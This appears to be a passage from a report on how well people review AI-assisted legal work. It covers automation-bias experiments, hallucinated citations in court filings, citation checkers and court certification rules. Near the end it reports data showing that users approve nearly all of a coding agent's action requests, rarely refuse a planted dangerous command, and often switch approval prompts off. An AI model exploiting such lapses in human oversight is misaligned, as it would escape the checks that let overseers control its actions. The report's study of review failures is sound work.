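| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.98 | about 24 |
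| Sworn declaration | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | about 49 |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.91 | about 13 |

The AI alone did better than unaided students on every requirement. Comparing the AI alone with the students who used it shows what the students added. Those students did better than the AI by one to three points on six requirements. For the date of last payment, the difference was two or three decisions out of 204. Worledge and colleagues did not find the students' overall advantage over the AI statistically significant, so it may be due to chance.

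On the last requirement, which compares the amount in the request with the amount in the complaint, the students made the AI's answers worse. They overrode more correct recommendations than wrong ones, with a net loss of about five decisions. (The May figures for this requirement were 0.90 for students alone, 0.93 for the AI and 0.90 for the two together.)

Students' accuracy on this requirement was almost the same without the assistant (0.90) as with it (0.91), but the kinds of error changed. Unaided students rejected 11 of the 18 requests that asked for too much. Students with the assistant rejected 17, but they also wrongly rejected slightly more of the sound requests. A defendant facing an inflated judgment would probably prefer the assisted results, though a court worried about delay might not.

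Recall is the share of defective requests that reviewers reject. In the May version, the students' recall fell with the assistant on two requirements, the debtor's address and the written-off balance, but by no more than two cases on either. After the researchers dropped some cases from the sample, recall on the balance rose with the assistant, from 0.79 to 0.86. On the debtor's address it still fell, from 13 of 19 defects to 12. There were too few cases to show whether the assistant makes people miss more defects.

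The students also got better at rejecting requests with defects so serious that they should have failed outright, from 73% to 82%. This gain calls for the same caution, because each group had only 11 such evaluations and the difference is a single case.

The difference between the unaided students and the court is much larger. The students rejected eight of their 11 seriously defective requests, and the court rejected none of six. Worledge and colleagues attribute the students' better results partly to an explicit checklist, which the court's standard procedure lacks, and to having ten minutes per case, while court staff average four. The samples differ, and students in an experiment may be more willing to reject a request than court staff are. Still, for the worst defects, the extra time and checklist may have helped more than the AI. Nobody has yet tested the assistant with four minutes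 per case, as the court would use it, but the researchers plan a year-long study at the court.

### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias is hard to measure because a reviewer who accepts a wrong answer might have reached the same answer alone. The Los Angeles study addresses this with a comparison group of students who worked without the assistant. For each wrong recommendation, Worledge and colleagues looked for cases where a student with the assistant accepted it but a student in the comparison group got the point right. They found a few such cases on several requirements. Students still corrected most of the assistant's errors, and correct recommendations prevented students' own mistakes more often than wrong ones misled them.

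The students caught more than half of the errors, which is better than much of the older research on automation suggests. The most likely reason is that they could check each recommendation against a highlighted passage in seconds. Worledge and colleagues designed the assistant this way because earlier experiments had found that free-form explanations made people rely more on wrong recommendations, while links to evidence made them rely less on them.

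The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from an AI. Participants corrected fewer of the AI's errors when doing so took extra work, and when they viewed AI more favourably. They were not lawyers and did not risk losing a licence, and the same report notes that the strength of automation bias varies with accountability. But a lawyer who has to leave the draft, log in to a database and read a forty-page opinion faces far more extra work than the participants did.

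Some software makes checking faster without making it more thorough. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, gave 206 law students legal complaints to analyse, with a one-sentence AI summary, AI highlighting in the text, both or neither. Highlighting cut the time by about 30% without reducing quality on any measure. Summaries alone made no difference, and students with both were faster than those with neither but slower than those with only highlighting.

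One plausible explanation is that highlighting keeps the reader in the original document, while a summary is another text to read and check. This fits what Swoopes and colleagues found in their interviews, where lawyers preferred faded text to summaries. However, the experiment did not test whether readers catch AI errors, and it covered single complaints, not the long files that agents produce. Two of the four researchers worked for Thomson Reuters, which already used the AI model commercially.

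Nielsen and colleagues also describe an earlier test by Norkute and others that comes closer to review. Two legally trained employees checked AI-written summaries of complaints for correctness. When the software highlighted the words that had most influenced the summary, the average check took 83 seconds instead of 148. Highlighting words that appeared in both the complaint and the summary did not save time. The employees said the time-saving highlighting also made them trust the summaries more. Trusting the summaries more would be dangerous if they were inaccurate, and the checking times don't show whether they were.

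### Overriding good advice

People who review AI recommendations also make the opposite mistake. Most of the evidence comes from criminal courts, where judges have used risk scores for years. The programs that produce these scores are much simpler than legal agents, but the evidence shows what practising judges do with advice they are free to reject.

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, reports a field experiment in which judges followed the recommendations of the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial risk score, 70% of the time. Several other studies found frequent overrides. The review also cites a 2019 laboratory experiment by Green and Chen, in which people who saw an algorithm's recommendations predicted more accurately than people who did not, but significantly less accurately than the algorithm alone. Overall, their departures from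 the algorithm's recommendations made the predictions worse.

In a study of 62 judges, a minority made more accurate decisions than they would have by following the algorithm's recommendations. These judges were less likely to release defendants who faced violent charges or had other aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although the address did little to predict misconduct before trial. Both groups overrode the software because of information about the defendant, but only the more accurate judges relied on information that mattered. *Man and machine* describes this evidence as suggestive because the sample is small.

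Overrides can be unfair as well as inaccurate. Virginia began giving judges risk scores in 2002, hoping to keep more nonviolent offenders out of prison. According to Stevenson and Doleac, whose research Nielsen and colleagues summarise, judges overrode the scores in ways that were more lenient to young defendants and harsher to Black defendants. The overall incarceration rate did not fall. A study that reported only the average effect of the scores would not have shown who gained and who lost from the judges' discretion.

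### Drafting with AI

Motions and memos are harder to score than yes-or-no decisions. In experiments on drafting, people usually write with an AI's help, and graders then assess the results without knowing who had help. The grades measure the finished product, which reflects any checking the writer did.

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomised trial of AI assistance in legal analysis. Law students with access to GPT-4 worked much faster, but the quality of their analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently.

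Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, tested two newer tools with 127 students from the universities of Minnesota and Michigan. Vincent AI, from the legal publisher vLex, retrieves legal sources and bases its answers on them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, worked through a problem at length before answering. The students completed six assignments, such as analysing a complaint and drafting a contract, which the researchers had developed with working lawyers. According to Needham (2025), in *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*, each student did two without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent, in a random arrangement.

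Both tools improved the work on four of the six assignments, o1-preview by roughly 10% to 28% and Vincent by 8% to 15%. Most of the improvement was in clarity, organisation and professionalism. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports that the evidence on accuracy was mixed. The exception was o1-preview on an assignment where a single complaint contained everything the student needed. The tools did not improve the one contract the students drafted.

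The result most relevant to human review is that students handed in work that still contained hallucinations, three in the assignments done with Vincent and 11 in those done with o1-preview. An earlier abstract of *AI-Powered Lawyering* reports that Vincent users had roughly as many hallucinations as students who used no AI. vLex's *Ready for Primetime* claims that Vincent hallucinates less than human researchers, which is more than the abstract supports. vLex and OpenAI gave the participants free access to their tools but did not fund the study.

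These totals are small. If every student completed every assignment, each group of results covers 254 pieces of work. The totals also do not measure what share of false statements the students caught, because they count only those that remained in the work. Three hallucinations could mean that Vincent produced three and the students caught none, or that it produced 30 and they caught 27. The difference between the tools may reflect their accuracy, the ease of checking Vincent's linked sources, or both. Knowing which would help a law firm decide how much to rely on its reviewers, even if it might not affect the firm's choice of product.

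The published article reports that the tools raised productivity by 50% to 130% on five of the six assignments. Some of that gain is faster drafting, but some could also be time saved by students skipping checks, which could let an invented case reach a judge.

### When AI revises a good memo

A Minnesota experiment shows how a human with the final decision can make a document worse by accepting an AI's changes. Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz published it in April 2026 as *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*. About 100 second- and third-year law students worked on a single unfamiliar problem, servitudes on personal property, which are restrictions that stay attached to an object when its owner sells it.

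Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes the four tasks. First, the students had up to 75 minutes to read five sources and write a memo that combined them into a legal rule. Half used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the others worked without AI. Everyone then answered six multiple-choice questions in ten minutes, without AI or the sources. Next, they had an hour to write a second memo applying the rule to a client's situation, again without AI. Finally, every student had 20 minutes to revise the second memo with Gemini.

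University of Minnesota Law School's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* reports that AI improved students' first memos by 50% to 70%. The same students then wrote better second memos without AI than the other students did. The researchers had registered the opposite prediction in advance, expecting students who used AI on the first memo to do worse later because they would have engaged less with the sources. In American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, a podcast episode from May 2026, Schwarcz explains that the advantage on the second memo disappears once the analysis accounts for the quality of the first. The students probably did better because the AI had given them a better grasp of the rule, which they kept.

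The researchers told the students with AI to read the sources as well, check the AI's account against them and ask follow-up questions. The experiment therefore tested AI use with verification, and students who simply copied the AI's answer might have learned much less. The result is evidence against the fear that AI immediately dulls a lawyer's judgment. It doesn't test for the slower loss of skill that Mitchell and colleagues describe, which would take months or years to appear.

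The final revision went less well. Students with weak memos improved them, but those with strong memos often made theirs slightly worse. These students had written the memos themselves and understood the problem better than most of the others, so they should have been good judges of the AI's changes, and they had full authority to reject them.

Schwarcz suspects that the students were tired near the end of a three-hour session, had too little time and deferred to the AI. He says an AI can make a sentence less precise by changing its wording, and that writers overlook such changes because they already know what they meant. He calls this speculation. The experiment cannot confirm it, because every student used AI for the revision and no comparison group spent the 20 minutes revising without it. Some of the decline could also be regression to the mean, because a memo that scored unusually high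 the first time, partly by luck, would tend to score lower the next time however the student revised it.

If Schwarcz is right, errors are harder to catch in the revision task than in the debt cases. A student who doubted the date of a last payment could click a link to check it, but a legal argument that AI has made slightly less precise can only be checked against the writer's earlier draft. A lawyer who lets an AI polish a finished memo should therefore at least view the changes one by one. Schwarcz advises against using AI when tired or short of time, which is when many lawyers turn to it.

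### Practising lawyers and judges

Nearly all these participants were students. The largest experiment with practising legal professionals, reported in *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to three groups. The first group, of 1,197, received a chatbot called JudgeGPT and six evening lectures on how to use it and check its answers. The second, of 180, received the chatbot and a general course on technology and law. The remaining 182 received only the general course. JudgeGPT runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models, searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes, and cites them in footnotes that a judge can open.

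The targeted training quadrupled chatbot use compared with the general course. It also shifted judges' use from open-ended legal questions, where false answers are more likely and harder to detect, to tasks such as improving their own text. Avoiding the questions an AI answers least reliably is also a form of oversight, and it adds no time to the final review.

Districts with more of the trained judges resolved more cases. Mehmood and colleagues estimate that a district with the median level of participation resolved 6.3% more cases, or 1,848 more a year. Appeals fell slightly. The researchers also used a GPT model to compare opinions that the same judge had written before and after the training, and the later ones were rated slightly better. The model's choice of the better opinion matched those of two experienced Pakistani lawyers 70.6% of the time, close to the 73.0% agreement between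 the lawyers themselves.

This is good evidence that judges can use AI at scale without an obvious drop in quality, but weak evidence about whether they catch its errors. Losing parties appeal if they can afford to and believe they have grounds, and a party without a lawyer may never notice that a cited judgment doesn't support the ruling. An AI that compares opinions for clarity and reasoning could also miss a false citation that reads well.

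Two other studies also don't show whether human checking corrects AI errors. Worledge and colleagues mention a test by Tan and others in which four lawyers who specialise in software intellectual property used a model to check compliance with dataset licences. The lawyers saved substantial time, but the researchers did not measure whether accuracy changed. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) had 7,651 participants evaluate decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who consulted an algorithm and kept the final authority. The study examined how fair each procedure seemed, not whether the human corrected the algorithm.

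No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have planted errors in AI-written legal work, mixed it with sound work, and counted what practising lawyers or judges change. Such an experiment would directly measure the catch rate, from the planted errors they correct, and the false override rate, from the sound passages they change.

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested how well five AI models could find citation errors that the researchers had inserted into 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. Working as an agent, GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but its combined score for finding errors and avoiding false alarms was only 55.0%. These figures imply that about six in ten of its alarms were false. It took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt, and all the models struggled with subtler errors. The same excerpts could be used to test lawyers and compare their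 results with the models'.

Such a test would also need to cover omissions, which *From Process to Evidence* argues a reviewer can find only by redoing the research. It cites a New York judge who complained of "jurisdictional slippage" in AI-generated filings, such as ignoring decisions of the appeals court that binds the trial court. A researcher could delete a controlling case from a sound memo and see how many reviewers ask for it. Specialists might do well because they would expect to see the case. If they did, it would show that the paper's argument is too broad for areas of law the reviewer knows well.

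Money is one obstacle. Schwarcz estimates that a trial like the one in Minnesota would need around 100 lawyers for three hours each, and says he has not found the funding. A large firm has enough lawyers to run such a trial itself, though it might not want to publish the result.

### What students, short sessions and older models leave open

Students may be worse reviewers than practising lawyers. Schwarcz expects senior lawyers to get more out of AI because much of their job is already judging other people's drafts, asking whether the author considered a counterargument and sending the work back. The students had 80 minutes of training, while court staff in Los Angeles often have months of experience and have handled hundreds of debt cases.

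Experience could also make oversight worse. A lawyer who has approved hundreds of good drafts has less reason to expect a bad one, and experienced judges have overridden risk scores for poor reasons. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), a survey of 380 Indian law students, those who had come across fabricated citations reported verifying AI output more often. If the same is true of lawyers, their diligence may depend less on seniority than on whether they have come across fabricated citations themselves. But the survey relied on students' own accounts of what they do, and it did not include practising advocates or judges.

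The Los Angeles students also had less at stake than a practising lawyer. They received a $100 gift card and a free dinner, and could not lose a client or a licence over a mistake. But they had nothing else to do for four hours, while a lawyer has other clients waiting.

Short sessions cannot show how habits change. Worledge and colleagues warn that people who use an assistant for weeks or months may come to rely on it too much or too little. There is some precedent for relying too little. Nielsen and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Stevenson in which the effect of risk scores faded over time, probably because judges went back to working as they had before. With a convenient drafting agent, reviewers seem at least as likely to drift towards approving everything. The sessions also contained many more defects than some reviewers will see at work. In the Los Angeles evaluations, about one request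 in six had a problem with the date of last payment. A reviewer who meets one error in several hundred drafts may stop looking, and an afternoon is too short for that to happen.

The models in these experiments are also old as of late 2026. Newer ones make fewer errors on many tasks, but the effect on review is hard to predict. If an updated assistant raised its accuracy on the date of last payment from 0.87 to 0.97, reviewers would need a ratio of c to f above 32, up from 7, to improve on its answers. The remaining errors might also be the subtle ones that people miss. On open-ended research, AI still leaves much more to fix. The best agent tested by Drozdov and colleagues fully answered fewer than half of the questions, and lawyers may have to redo much of the research to find what is missing.

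## How false citations get past human review

Court filings provide the best record of failed human review because the opposing side has a reason to check a filing's citations, and a judge who learns of a false one may write about it in a public decision. In April 2025, Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, began collecting these decisions from around the world.

### What the court record shows

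Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, usually a fake citation. It also includes some in which the use of AI was not confirmed. Vaquill, a legal data company, analysed a download of the database and counted 2,184 cases as of October 10, 2026, 1,492 of them American. The total had reached 2,334 by November 23, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

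In Vaquill's count, people without lawyers account for 59% of the American cases (885) and lawyers for 39% (587). In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, the British barrister Matthew Lee (2026) classifies 64 of 100 confirmed or suspected incidents as involving people without lawyers and 18 as involving lawyers. The rest are mixed or unclear.

People without a lawyer usually have no professional to check what the AI wrote, so only cases where a lawyer submitted the false citations show professional review failing. The United States had 4 such cases in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in 2026 by early October.

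Most lawyers found to have filed false citations work alone or in small firms. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 American cases up to October 2025 and found that 90% of the firms involved had 25 lawyers or fewer. Small firms have fewer people to check a brief, but they also make up much of the profession, so the figure doesn't show that their lawyers are more careless.

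The number of new cases seems to have fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by late November. Charlotin told Robert that better AI models and tools are largely responsible. But part of the decline probably reflects a delay in finding cases. At the start of April, OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) put the total at just over 1,200. The November figures imply about 1,400 cases from before April, so Charlotin seems to have found nearly 200 later. The counts for recent quarters will probably rise in the same way. Judges who no longer find false citations remarkable may also mention them only in passing, which would keep them out of the database.

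### Why the database cannot give an error rate

A false citation enters the database only if somebody notices it, the court discusses it in a decision and Charlotin learns of the decision. Nobody knows how many false citations go unnoticed.

The number of filings that lawyers prepared with AI is also unknown. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, a report by Clio, which sells software to law firms, divides the documented American cases by the roughly 40 million lawsuits filed since January 2023 and gets a rate of one in 41,000. Clio concedes that the true rate is almost certainly higher because some bad citations go unnoticed. The figure also understates the rate among filings prepared with AI, because the 40 million include lawsuits in which nobody used it.

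Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* (November 2026) reports signs of AI-assisted drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints examined from Santa Clara County, California. The estimate depends heavily on method. One detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints at different settings, and the researchers used known hallucination cases to calibrate their own figure. Even a reliable estimate for complaints might not apply to motions and appeal briefs, which usually cite far more case law.

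A fair comparison would also require knowing how often people make such errors without AI. When Liu and colleagues were developing their test of AI citation checkers, one of the checkers found several citation errors in briefs that lawyers had filed with state supreme courts before language models existed.

### Mata v. Avianca: asking the AI to confirm its own work

In the best-known case, a man sued the airline Avianca for personal injury in a New York federal court, and Avianca moved to dismiss the claim. His lawyers' research subscription had limited coverage of federal cases, so they used ChatGPT to look for precedents. Their response to the motion cited at least six decisions that did not exist and included invented quotations.

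In Mata v. Avianca, the plaintiff's lawyers cited cases that ChatGPT had invented. Avianca's lawyers and then the judge questioned whether the cases existed. The plaintiff's lawyers could have looked for them in a law library or another firm's database, but they stood by the citations and submitted supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel found that they had acted in bad faith and fined them and their firm $5,000.

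A check is of little use if it relies on the source of the error, but lawyers have repeated this mistake. The journalist Joanna Goodman describes a 2026 English insolvency case, *Cork v Smith*, in which a judge queried a citation from the large firm Pinsent Masons. The junior associate responsible replied with another AI-generated explanation, which was also inaccurate. The chat transcript contained repeated reminders to check citations against authoritative sources. The lawyers running the case didn't know that the associate had used AI, so they had no particular reason to look for AI errors.

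Even the databases that lawyers use to verify citations briefly contained a fake opinion cited in *Mata v. Avianca*. Judge Castel had attached the opinion, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his decision as an example. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, at first imported its full text and added links to the citations in it. They removed the text within days and now put warnings on decisions that discuss false authorities.

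### Sullivan & Cromwell: policy, training and a citation check

On April 9, 2026, the Wall Street firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court on behalf of the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings. The firm had more safeguards than most of the practices in Charlotin's database. *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors* (Wilbur, 2026) describes training that tells lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything" and an office manual that requires them to check all AI output independently before it leaves the firm. Lawyers had to complete two training modules before using generative AI, and the firm tracked completion.

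The people who prepared the motion did not follow the AI policy. The firm's ordinary citation review should have caught the errors regardless of their source, but it missed both AI hallucinations and other mistakes that seem to have been at least partly human. Boies Schiller Flexner, the opposing firm, found the problems. In a letter to the judge dated April 18, Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) admitted that the motion contained hallucinations and listed corrections. The partner who signed the letter had learned of the errors two days earlier, a week after the motion was filed.

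Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court* counts 42 inaccuracies, while ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI* reports around three dozen, including some clerical errors unrelated to AI. Several of the other errors were passages attributed to real cases that do not contain them. Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing* notes that the firm's apology letter does not identify the AI tool.

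The citation review was the firm's only safeguard that involved looking at the motion itself. The policy and the training both depended on the drafters choosing to verify their work, and a record of completed training shows only that they knew they should. The review also missed human errors, so it was probably too weak even for motions drafted without AI.

### Del Biaggio v. Bansen: two people, no check

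In *Del Biaggio v. Bansen*, a July 2026 decision that Reason excerpted at length, a California appeals court considered a brief with fictitious quotations on important points. The lawyer, Floyd, told the court that his office required a human to verify all AI output against primary sources.

Floyd's paralegal had verified every source in an earlier draft. He then added new AI-supplied quotations during breaks in another trial. He says he asked her to verify them, but after what she called "a brief exchange" she believed he had already done so, and they filed a version of the brief she had not checked.

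Two people were supposed to check the AI's work before it reached the court, but the second review added nothing. Two reviewers who each miss one error in five would together miss only one in 25, provided each checks as carefully as they would alone. If either relaxes because the other is checking, the second review adds less.

The court held that Floyd's plan would have been inadequate even if the paralegal had understood him. The State Bar's guidance requires a lawyer to review AI output before it goes to court, and an earlier California decision, *Noland v. Land of the Free*, requires lawyers to read the authorities they cite. Floyd had not planned to read the cases he added or to have another lawyer read them.

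A paralegal who searched the opinions for the quotations would probably have found that they weren't there, so the plan might have stopped these errors. It would have been less effective against a real quotation that did not support Floyd's argument, because recognising that takes legal judgment.

Floyd also had a warning that the paralegal may not have had. The quotations stated exactly the proposition he needed, and one was supposedly written by the California Supreme Court 26 years earlier, yet he had not found them when he researched the same question for the trial court. The judges called this a red flag. A lawyer who knows the field can suspect an authority that seems too convenient, but only if they stop to think about it. Floyd paid the court $1,500, partly because he waited more than three months to correct the brief.

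In all three American cases, opposing lawyers raised the problem. They were independent of the drafter and, unlike most internal reviewers, stood to gain from finding mistakes. Much legal work has no opposing lawyer to check it. Defendants in the Los Angeles debt cases rarely respond. Alex Smith of the software company iManage told Goodman that AI mistakes in contracts will stay hidden until something goes wrong.

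### Which check finds which error

Errors in AI-written legal work differ in what a reviewer must do to find them.

| Error | Check that finds it | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | Look up the citation and compare the case name | A case-law database |
| False quotation | Search the opinion for the quoted words | The full text of the opinion |
| Real case misdescribed | Read the relevant part of the opinion | Legal understanding |
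| Adverse authority omitted | Research the question independently | Time and knowledge of the field |
| Wrong strategy | Compare the argument with the alternatives and the client's aims | Knowledge of the client and the dispute |

An invented case is the easiest false citation to catch, because checking whether the case exists takes perhaps a minute. Advocate's *How AI introduces errors into your documents*, written for trial lawyers, makes the same point and notes that many lawyers have still been sanctioned for citing invented cases. The reviewer must check the case name as well as the citation number, since an AI can attach an invented name to the citation of a real but unrelated case. Westlaw and Lexis have both occasionally linked fake cases to real ones in this way.

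False quotations take slightly longer to find, because the reviewer has to open the opinion. In February 2026, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*).

Searching for a cited case to confirm that it exists does not reveal whether the AI has misdescribed it. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) gave the example of a lawyer asking whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The AI tools from Westlaw and Lexis might answer that the state's courts are split and cite a real case for the conditions under which one court would allow the defence, but the case "does not say what the AI assistant said it says."

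The Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd* shows how a correction can remove an obvious error but leave one that is harder to detect. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Richard Rollo, who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, used an AI search tool to revise a brief and assigned the citation check to a junior attorney and a paralegal. In January 2026, his opponents reported invented quotations. The next day, Rollo filed a corrected brief that removed the quotation marks but kept the same false descriptions of the cases, so a search for false quotations would have found nothing wrong.

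Checking citations cannot reveal omitted authority or a bad strategy, because the reviewer starts from the cases in the draft. A motion may pass this check and still omit a binding decision that defeats it, or annoy an opponent with whom the client hoped to settle.

Court records are weak evidence of which errors are most common. Opponents and judges can easily find invented cases and prove conclusively that they don't exist, and they have good reason to report them. If a lawyer chooses a weak argument over a strong one, the client may lose, but the case won't be recorded in a database of hallucinations.

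### Error rates of legal research tools

Retrieval-augmented generation should reduce invented cases, and some vendors once advertised their products as free of hallucinations. Varun Magesh and colleagues tested that claim in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024; journal version 2025) and found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters.

Many of these hallucinations concerned real law. Westlaw's tool, for example, cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for the rule that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has recovered part of the loan money. The court held the opposite. The tool also described a Nebraska case as reversing another US Supreme Court decision, which a state court cannot do. A lawyer might catch the second mistake from general knowledge, but would have to read *Robers* to catch the first.

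These rates describe products from 2024 and are too old to serve as estimates for current ones. In the newer benchmark by Drozdov and colleagues, which uses different questions and definitions, a faulty citation was the only fault in 4.3% of runs. Liu and colleagues found no consistent decline in the share of citations that successive GPT models invented. This is hard to reconcile with Charlotin's view that better models explain the falling number of court cases, unless lawyers are increasingly using tools that search for cases instead of relying on a model's memory.

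Products designed for lawyers also appear in court cases involving false citations. Most American entries involving lawyers don't identify the tool, but Vaquill found 117 that do. About 57 name ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers. In *United States v. Farris*, from April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a Thomson Reuters product whose answers link to their sources. The appeals court warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers."

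### Automated citation checkers

Software can look up every citation in a brief and search the opinions for the quoted words, even when a human reviewer might get bored or assume that a colleague has already checked. It would probably have flagged the fabrications in Mata and Del Biaggio. Charlotin has built such a checker, called PelAIkan, so he stands to benefit from the view that hallucinations are largely a technical problem.

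Deciding whether a real case supports a sentence is harder, and a checker that uses a language model for this can be wrong. In the test by Liu and colleagues, most of GPT-5's alarms were false even though the researchers had inserted errors on purpose, and errors should be rarer in a careful lawyer's work. Suppose a brief has 50 citations, one of them wrong, and a checker finds 84% of wrong citations, as GPT-5 did, but also flags 10% of correct ones. On average it would raise about five false alarms, and it would usually flag the real error too. Checking six citations takes less time than checking 50, but a lawyer who has dismissed five false alarms may also dismiss the alarm for the real error.

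A lawyer can also respond to a correct warning in the wrong way. If a checker reports that a quotation does not appear in the opinion, the quickest way to clear the warning is to delete the quotation marks, as Rollo did. Replacing the authority without reading the new one is no safer. Mike Masnick reported in June 2026 that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, had filed a corrected brief that contained more fake cases.

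Checkers are still worth using because they can remove most invented cases and false quotations with little effort, which leaves the lawyer more time to read the opinions. But a firm may treat a clean report as the whole review. It could then make fewer embarrassing errors but as many omissions as before, and opponents and judges would be unlikely to point out the omissions.

### Court certification rules

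Some courts require lawyers to certify that they have checked their citations. In late May 2026, the Florida Supreme Court amended the state's rules to require verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited." The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, imposed a two-year certification requirement on one firm it had sanctioned. The Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, considered a rule for all lawyers in its courts but declined to adopt one. Practice can vary within a single state. Denning found in *Artificial Intelligence, Local Orders, and the Courts* that North Carolina's Supreme Court had no rule on AI and that only one of the state's trial court districts had issued an order.

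The main argument against these rules is that lawyers who sign a federal filing already certify that they made a reasonable inquiry. Clio doubts that courts need a new rule. A specific certificate could still remind a hurried lawyer to check the citations just before filing. Pfefferkorn suggests that repeated, universal requirements might reduce the number of false-citation cases, but expects some lawyers to certify that they understand the risk and then file false citations anyway.

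The recent failures support that doubt. Sullivan & Cromwell's lawyers had a written duty to verify AI output, and Rollo led his firm's internal AI training. If Floyd's account is right, he believed his paralegal had checked the quotations, so he could have signed a general certificate in good faith. A certificate that named who read each authority, and which version of the brief they checked, would probably have revealed that no one had checked the new quotations, because Floyd and his paralegal would each have had to enter a name beside them.

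Florida's wording clearly covers invented cases, but it is less certain whether "accurately cited" also covers a real case that the brief misdescribes. A bill introduced in New York in November 2026 is more explicit, though it applies to judges' own writing. According to Brinsa, it would make it misconduct for a judge to knowingly or recklessly use fabricated authority, including a materially false description of a real decision. Neither text requires anyone to certify that they looked for omitted cases.

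## Choosing which steps a human must check

A firm has to decide which steps a lawyer checks, because rechecking everything an agent does saves little time and checking nothing leaves the lawyer with no control. *From Process to Evidence* suggests using three measures from risk analysis, which are how often a step goes wrong, how much harm an error does, and how likely somebody is to catch the error before it does harm. Review is most valuable where errors are common or harmful and no later step would reveal them. But lawyers have almost no data on how often a particular tool fails at a particular task, so they usually have to guess.

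### Five places for human review

| What the human reviews | What this catches | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every finished output | Errors visible in the text | Omissions, and harm the agent did while working | Time for every document, and attention that fades |
| Every consequential action | Wrong recipients, premature filings, deletions | Bad reasoning behind an action that looks normal | An interruption for each action |
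| The plan, before work starts | A misunderstood goal or a missing issue | Mistakes in carrying out the plan | A few minutes per task |
| A random sample | Frequent errors, and the overall error rate | Most individual errors | As much as the firm chooses |
| Cases the agent escalates | Cases that the system marks as doubtful | Errors that come with no sign of doubt | More as the threshold gets stricter |

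Garfield.Law, an English firm that uses AI to recover small debts, started by having a human check every output. Its co-founder, Philip Young, says in Legal IT Insider's *UK regulator gives green light to tech-only law firm Garfield.Law* that he will move to "a risk-based sampling approach" over time. Law Gazette observed that he could not keep checking everything himself if the system became popular. Thomas (2026) reports in *Future of law* that a lawyer still checks the documents that language models help to write, but rarely changes one. Young concludes that the human in the loop may soon be "more a risk factor than a benefit".

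Young could be right, because a reviewer with very few errors to fix can easily spoil more answers than they correct. But a reviewer who has stopped reading closely would also make few changes, and Young gives no figures that would rule this out. Garfield also needs less checking than most legal agents because, according to the SRA, the English solicitors' regulator, it cannot propose case law, which is the step most prone to hallucinations.

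Having a person approve each consequential action puts the check where the harm would occur, but it works only if people read the requests. The best data come from software development. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests to act. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

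The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a lawyer whose name is on a motion. Anthropic was also arguing for an automated check to replace these approvals. Even so, a catch rate this low for obvious dangers should concern any firm that relies on frequent approvals. Frequent requests also lead people to switch approvals off. In Anthropic's data, 62% of users had at some point stopped the software from asking, either altogether or for system commands.

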